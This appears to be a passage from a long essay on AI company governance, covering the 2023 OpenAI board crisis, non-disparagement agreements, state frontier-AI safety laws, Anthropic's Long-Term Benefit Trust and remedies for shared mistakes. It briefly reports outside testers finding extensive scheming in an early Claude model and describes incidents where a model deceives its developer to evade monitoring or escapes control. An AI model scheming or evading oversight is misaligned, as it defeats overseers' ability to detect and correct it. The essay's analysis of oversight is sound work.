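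Murati's private messages show how differently she spoke to the two sides. In 14 hours that Sunday and Monday, she and Altman exchanged 78 texts about whether he could return. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", as if she were hearing them for the first time. Toner thought Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati says she knew at every point that she had to provide stability and hold the team together.

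The board explained itself badly. Its second statement, on the Sunday, added only that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented the directors from supervising the company, and gave no examples. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors may have wanted to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit, but their silence meant employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation against him.

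Secrecy had also damaged the board's reasoning. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. That fear may have been justified, but the secrecy meant that nobody who disagreed with the memo read it before the vote. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and later said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Asking a few trusted managers how their teams might react would have risked a leak, but it could have corrected a forecast that was badly wrong.

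Both sides showed poor epistemic health, and it didn't take an unusual doctrine to cause it. The directors relied on a small circle who shared their suspicions, and the employees relied on public signals from executives who were hiding what they thought. Effective altruists' habit of deferring to trusted members doesn't explain the result either, since the staff who supported Altman converged faster and in larger numbers.

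### Non-disparagement agreements and the right to warn

In March 2024, the new board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. It also reinstated Altman as a director and appointed three new ones. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

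In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

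Such agreements distort what outsiders can learn. Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 40 of them with serious concerns, and 35 of those 40 sign an agreement. Outsiders will hear from at most five critics and may assume the other 95 were satisfied. Former employees are among the best witnesses to a company's mistakes, because they know its work and no longer need to please its managers. The agreements can't have caused the near-unanimity of November 2023, but they would have made it harder to discover later how many of the employees who signed the letter had doubts.

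In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies knew much more than the public about the risks of their systems and had financial reasons not to share that knowledge, and that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Signing this letter brought no obvious financial gain, unlike signing the 2023 letter.

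In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged employees from reporting to regulators, according to *OpenAIが非営利法人の支配下にある営利企業への組織再編を完了した*, a page on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that records disputes about AI companies. OpenAI also disbanded two safety teams that year, Campbell's and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Campbell left because she saw nowhere else in the company to do her work.

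The argument about speaking up has continued. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that OpenAI had dismissed several safety researchers, who said their colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns. An alleged breach of trust might be a real leak or a pretext, and outsiders can't tell which without evidence from both sides.

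### Who could dismiss Altman now

When Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, Altman was planning to end the nonprofit's control of the business, according to *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. On October 28, 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. Only the Foundation appoints the company's board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026).

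Musk asked the court to undo the conversion and lost in May 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026), and the verdict leaves questions about Altman's candor unresolved. Musk has said he will appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still has the formal power to replace the people who run OpenAI, but using that power could now be very expensive for it. At the end of 2025, it held shares worth about $140 billion and rights to further shares worth another $27 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If dismissing a chief executive cut the share price by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares alone, over 300 times what it gave in grants in 2025. A stock market listing would make such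 a loss visible within minutes. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 without deciding on a date, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

Anthropic has divided power differently. Its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when it went public in November, but an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Directors chosen by the trust could in principle dismiss a founder, but they would still need enough employees to stay afterward. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they lost because almost nobody was willing to keep working at the company without him.

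## Outside audit, protected dissent and broader training as remedies

A remedy for an AI company's errors has to address their cause. More legal power, for example, would not have helped OpenAI's directors, because they lacked the support of their staff. If a company's employees think alike because of whom it hires, philosophy lectures for engineering students will change little.

| Cause | Remedy | Sign that the remedy works |
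|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hire from more fields, and hire people who disagree | New employees' forecasts differ from those of existing staff, and still differ a year later |
| Training effect | Change what technical students learn | Students on the new course think or act differently from similar students on the old one |
| Isolation | Regular contact with outsiders | People sometimes change their plans because of an outsider's objection |
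| Errors that most staff share | Outside audits and protection for employees who dissent | Auditors or dissenters find mistakes that managers had missed |

The remedies in the last row have advanced furthest, because three American states now require some of them by law.

### What the state laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026.

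The three laws share much of their wording. Their main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These duties do not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Each company must publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

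| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

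Earlier drafts of the New York law included audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

### Checking a company against its own plan

Each company chooses its own thresholds for danger. Suppose a company's framework defines a model as safe if it answers fewer than 20 percent of the questions on a weapons knowledge test, and a new model answers 15 percent. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result honestly and followed its rule. But if the test badly underestimates what the model can do, the company will pass the audit with a dangerous model. All three states can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but none penalizes a company for carefully following a complete framework that rests on a mistaken idea.

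The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but all three exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption could protect shared mistakes, because people who share a mistake usually believe it sincerely, and a company could call dozens of experts to testify that it was reasonable.

The Illinois audit goes somewhat further than the other requirements. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes it as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and employ or contract people with technical expertise in AI safety. The audit covers the whole section of the law that contains the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could in principle challenge a company's claims about risk.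 Such a challenge might expose a shared mistake, but the auditor does not have to repeat the company's tests or design better ones.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bars each side from having a financial interest in the other, and companies can't make payment depend on the result. But an auditor who wants the same contract next year still has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in 2013 on several hundred industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.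 These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of random assignment alone is unclear. Illinois has adopted only part of the package, and judging an AI safety plan leaves more room for leniency than measuring pollution does.

Companies also helped shape the audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information. Some of this influence is reasonable, since a company knows what an auditor would need to see. The public will see only a summary and a redacted report, which the company will also send to the state.

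Incident reports are better suited to exposing a shared mistake, because an accident can show that everyone at a company was wrong. But they often arrive late, since three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies could report such deception before anyone is hurt, but staff who believe the model is basically safe may decide that its behavior doesn't meet the definition.

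All three states let the public report incidents too, and will publish combined, anonymous information about the reports. If several companies had the same kind of accident, a regulator could notice an error common to the whole industry. The laws also require companies to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries stay confidential, but without them few outsiders would learn anything about those models.

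### Whom an employee may tell

An employee who notices a shared mistake needs to be able to report it without losing her job. California and Illinois forbid AI companies from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager who can investigate, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. They need not show a report to a director accused in it.

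In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights in the workplace. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that a safety test is badly designed may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law could protect her if she reported a violation, but a test designed badly by honest mistake may not be one.

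The laws also omit two requests from the right-to-warn letter: a channel to an independent organization and protection for going public when other channels fail. Employees must take their concerns to managers, who may share the mistake, or to officials, who may lack the expertise to recognize it.

Companies had some channels before the laws. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. When Anthropic introduced that version, it admitted some minor breaches of the previous one, including completing a set of evaluations three days late. It did not say that an anonymous report had uncovered them. Such a channel mostly catches departures from a plan, though a confident employee could use it to question the plan itself.

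Nobody outside the companies and the state government knows how often employees have used the California protections. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymous figures. A low number could mean either that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has also tried to build outside oversight into its ownership. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders can normally elect, remove and sue directors, while members of the public cannot, even if the company's technology harms them. Anthropic therefore gave special shares to a five-seat trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. The number of directors the trustees can elect and remove has grown over time to a majority of the board.

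The only publicly known uses of this power are appointments. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. By early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), that left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee, could break a tie.

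Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of a later appointment. This arrangement protects them from shareholders, but it doesn't stop them from choosing people like themselves.

The membership has changed a good deal. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research center, and Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruist organization. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. These trustees knew the subject well but probably shared many of the founders' assumptions. By October 2026, Shah's fellow trustees were a national security expert, a Harvard physicist and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s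 dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

The newer trustees are more likely to question beliefs common only among AI insiders, but they may be less able to tell whether a technical claim about a model is wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He also concludes from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

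Anthropic deliberately let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, so that the experiment could be corrected if it failed. The required majority rises as the technology becomes more powerful, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the Trust. Four days before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted that the Trust could block important decisions but operated under undisclosed terms.

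Appointing directors requires little sacrifice from the company. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit conflicts with profit. Deciding whether to withhold a profitable model would be such a test. The trustees would also need to recognize the danger when most of the company's experts did not, and those experts would be their main source of information.

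### Testing before release

Outside testers can supply independent information because they examine the model itself, not only the company's account of it. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version that it judged much less deceptive. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published the results.

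Apollo's warning is the clearest known case of outside testers telling a company something it needed to know. But Anthropic chose the tester and decided for itself that it had fixed the problem. The state laws don't change this, since none requires outside testing before a release. A company must describe how it uses outside testers and report how far they were involved with each new model, but it can comply by reporting that they had no involvement.

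Testers may also share a company's assumptions. Many come from the AI safety community, and some used to work at the companies they now test. They are therefore more likely to look for dangers that the community already takes seriously, such as deception, than for ones it has overlooked. Rival companies have a stronger motive to find fault with each other, but their staff have read the same papers and use similar tests. Letting several groups with different funders and backgrounds choose their own tests would reduce the problem. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators in the company, which would give them much better access but might make them think more like employees.

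### Humanities for engineers

Martin Rose proposed an educational remedy in *Immunising the Mind*, a 2015 British Council paper that drew on Gambetta and Hertog's count of engineers among violent Islamists. He argued that technical courses in the Middle East and North Africa often taught students to memorize a single correct answer, which left them poorly prepared to question a recruiter who offered the same kind of certainty about politics and religion. He wanted technical students to study the humanities and social sciences, and science teachers to encourage more argument and doubt. He also pointed out that the Islamic State had closed university courses in subjects such as law and philosophy.

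Rose's proposal assumes that training has a large effect, but the Egyptian arrests and the American student surveys gave little support for this. Humanities students were also common in the violent left-wing groups of the 1970s, so studying history or literature is no general protection against extremism. The Islamic State may have closed philosophy courses because they taught rival doctrines, regardless of how the courses affected students' habits of thought.

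Rose's criticism of teaching methods is more convincing than his hope of preventing terrorism. Learning to deal with uncertainty is useful to any engineer, even if it prevents no violence. Testing directly whether such teaching reduces violence would be almost impossible. In the invented country from the first section, about one engineer in 4,100 was an extremist. To have a good chance of detecting the effect of a course that halved this rate, researchers would have to follow nearly 400,000 engineers, only half of whom took the course.

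Trials of ethics teaching therefore measure more ordinary outcomes. In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics courses in the sciences and found an average improvement of about half a standard deviation. That is large for a course, but many of the studies tested students on material close to what they had just learned. In a 2005 study at Georgia Tech, Matthew Drake and colleagues found that neither a full ethics course nor a short module inside an engineering course clearly improved students' moral reasoning more than ordinary teaching did. In 2018, Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make decisions in ethically difficult situations. Reading a professional code of ethics beforehand made no detectable difference to their choices.

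The rest of the degree may also weaken the effect of an ethics course. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges and reported in 2014 that their concern for public welfare declined during their studies and didn't recover after they graduated. Students from programs that put more emphasis on ethics and social issues kept more of this concern, though these programs may have attracted students who cared more from the start.

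A randomized trial by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradley Cokelet and Peter Singer shows that philosophy teaching can change behavior. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among students who discussed meat, the share of campus restaurant purchases that included it fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the share among the other students didn't change. The teaching affected behavior on the subject the students had discussed, so by analogy, engineers would probably gain more from arguing about the risks and limits of the systems they build than from a general course in literature.

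### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A company can't wait for universities to change, but it can change how its own teams make decisions. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students heard several actors give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched a fourth, then gave their own. They repeated the wrong answer about 37 percent of the time, although people judging alone almost never erred. When one actor gave the right answer, students went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Errors fell to about 9 percent even when the dissenter's answer was further from the truth than the majority's.

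A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, by showing that not everyone agrees. If an OpenAI executive had openly expressed doubts about Altman in 2023, others might have found it easier to withhold their signatures. But judging the lengths of lines among strangers is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe, and the students' salaries didn't depend on the majority.

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's plan. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan gave 120 business students a management problem to solve in small groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with the process and with one another. A company could easily give up the method for that reason, even if it improves decisions.

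Sincere dissent seems to work better than an assigned devil's advocate. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared several kinds of assigned devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed, and the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues put about 200 managers and other employees into groups to discuss an investment and then choose more articles to read about it. Groups that had agreed from the start mostly chose articles supporting their decision. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, but genuine disagreement reduced it more.

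Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each person received different facts, so a group could find the best candidate only by pooling them. Groups whose members all favored the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever succeeded. Groups that disagreed did much better, even when nobody had started with the right choice, mainly because they discussed the facts more intensively.

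These results depend on someone in the group knowing the missing fact. If everyone at a company relies on the same faulty test, more intensive discussion may reveal nothing, and an outsider with different evidence would help more. The experiments also lasted only hours, while a real dissenter works with the same colleagues for years.

### Mixed teams and contact with outsiders

Hiring from more disciplines could bring in new facts and sincere disagreement, but its average effect on team performance is small. A 2011 meta-analysis by Suzanne Bell and colleagues found that teams with more varied professional backgrounds performed slightly better, with a correlation of around 0.1. This means the more varied of two teams would do better about 53 percent of the time. The advantage was greatest in design and product development, and teams whose members held different degrees tended to be more creative.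 The meta-analysis did not measure how often teams notice mistakes their members share.

Hiring people from more disciplines also doesn't guarantee a wider range of opinions. Philosophers developed many of the ideas about extinction that worry AI researchers, so a company that hired more philosophers might end up with more agreement. If it wants disagreement, it has to look for it directly. In a 2019 study of Wikipedia, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated editors' politics from their past edits. Articles edited by a mix of liberals and conservatives were higher quality than those edited mostly by one side. That might be because the editors checked each other's claims, though articles with mixed editors may also differ in other ways.

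A few new employees would hardly change the average view. If a tenth of Anthropic's staff held the public's views, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would fall only from 91 to about 86 percent. Asch's results suggest that a small minority could still matter, provided its members speak openly and don't adopt their colleagues' opinions.

Contact with outsiders doesn't quickly produce agreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of structured discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median stayed at about 0.1 percent. Both groups learned where they disagreed, which is useful, but listening to outsiders can't be expected to correct a shared error on its own. Brennan's advice to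 keep friends outside a group aims more modestly to make leaving easier and help people notice mistreatment.

Outsiders have ideologies too. A trustee from national security may worry too much about China, an economist may assume markets will adjust, and a critic of the industry may refuse to believe its products work. Replacing one uniform group of overseers with another would only change which mistakes go unnoticed. It would be better to choose overseers who are likely to be wrong about different things, and to publish their reasoning so that others can check it.

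### Screening individuals

A company or government could instead watch or reject people with certain degrees or beliefs. Screening by degree would work badly, as the base-rate example in the first section shows, and would be especially pointless in an AI company, where most of the staff have technical degrees.

Screening by personality or belief would do little better. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees would seriously sabotage its work for an ideological cause. A questionnaire that identified 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of everyone else would be far more accurate than any known test. It would still miss one saboteur and flag the other 4 along with about 250 other employees, so more than 98 percent of the people flagged would be innocent.

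Such screening would also be unfair, because it would punish people for what a tiny minority of similar people had done. It is safer to limit what any one person can do, for example by requiring two people to approve access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). That rule applies equally to ideologues, thieves and careless employees, so nobody has to identify them in advance.

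A test for unusual beliefs would also weaken the other remedies. Employees who think their company is making a terrible mistake hold an unusual belief by definition, and they would learn to keep quiet if managers treated that belief as a warning sign.
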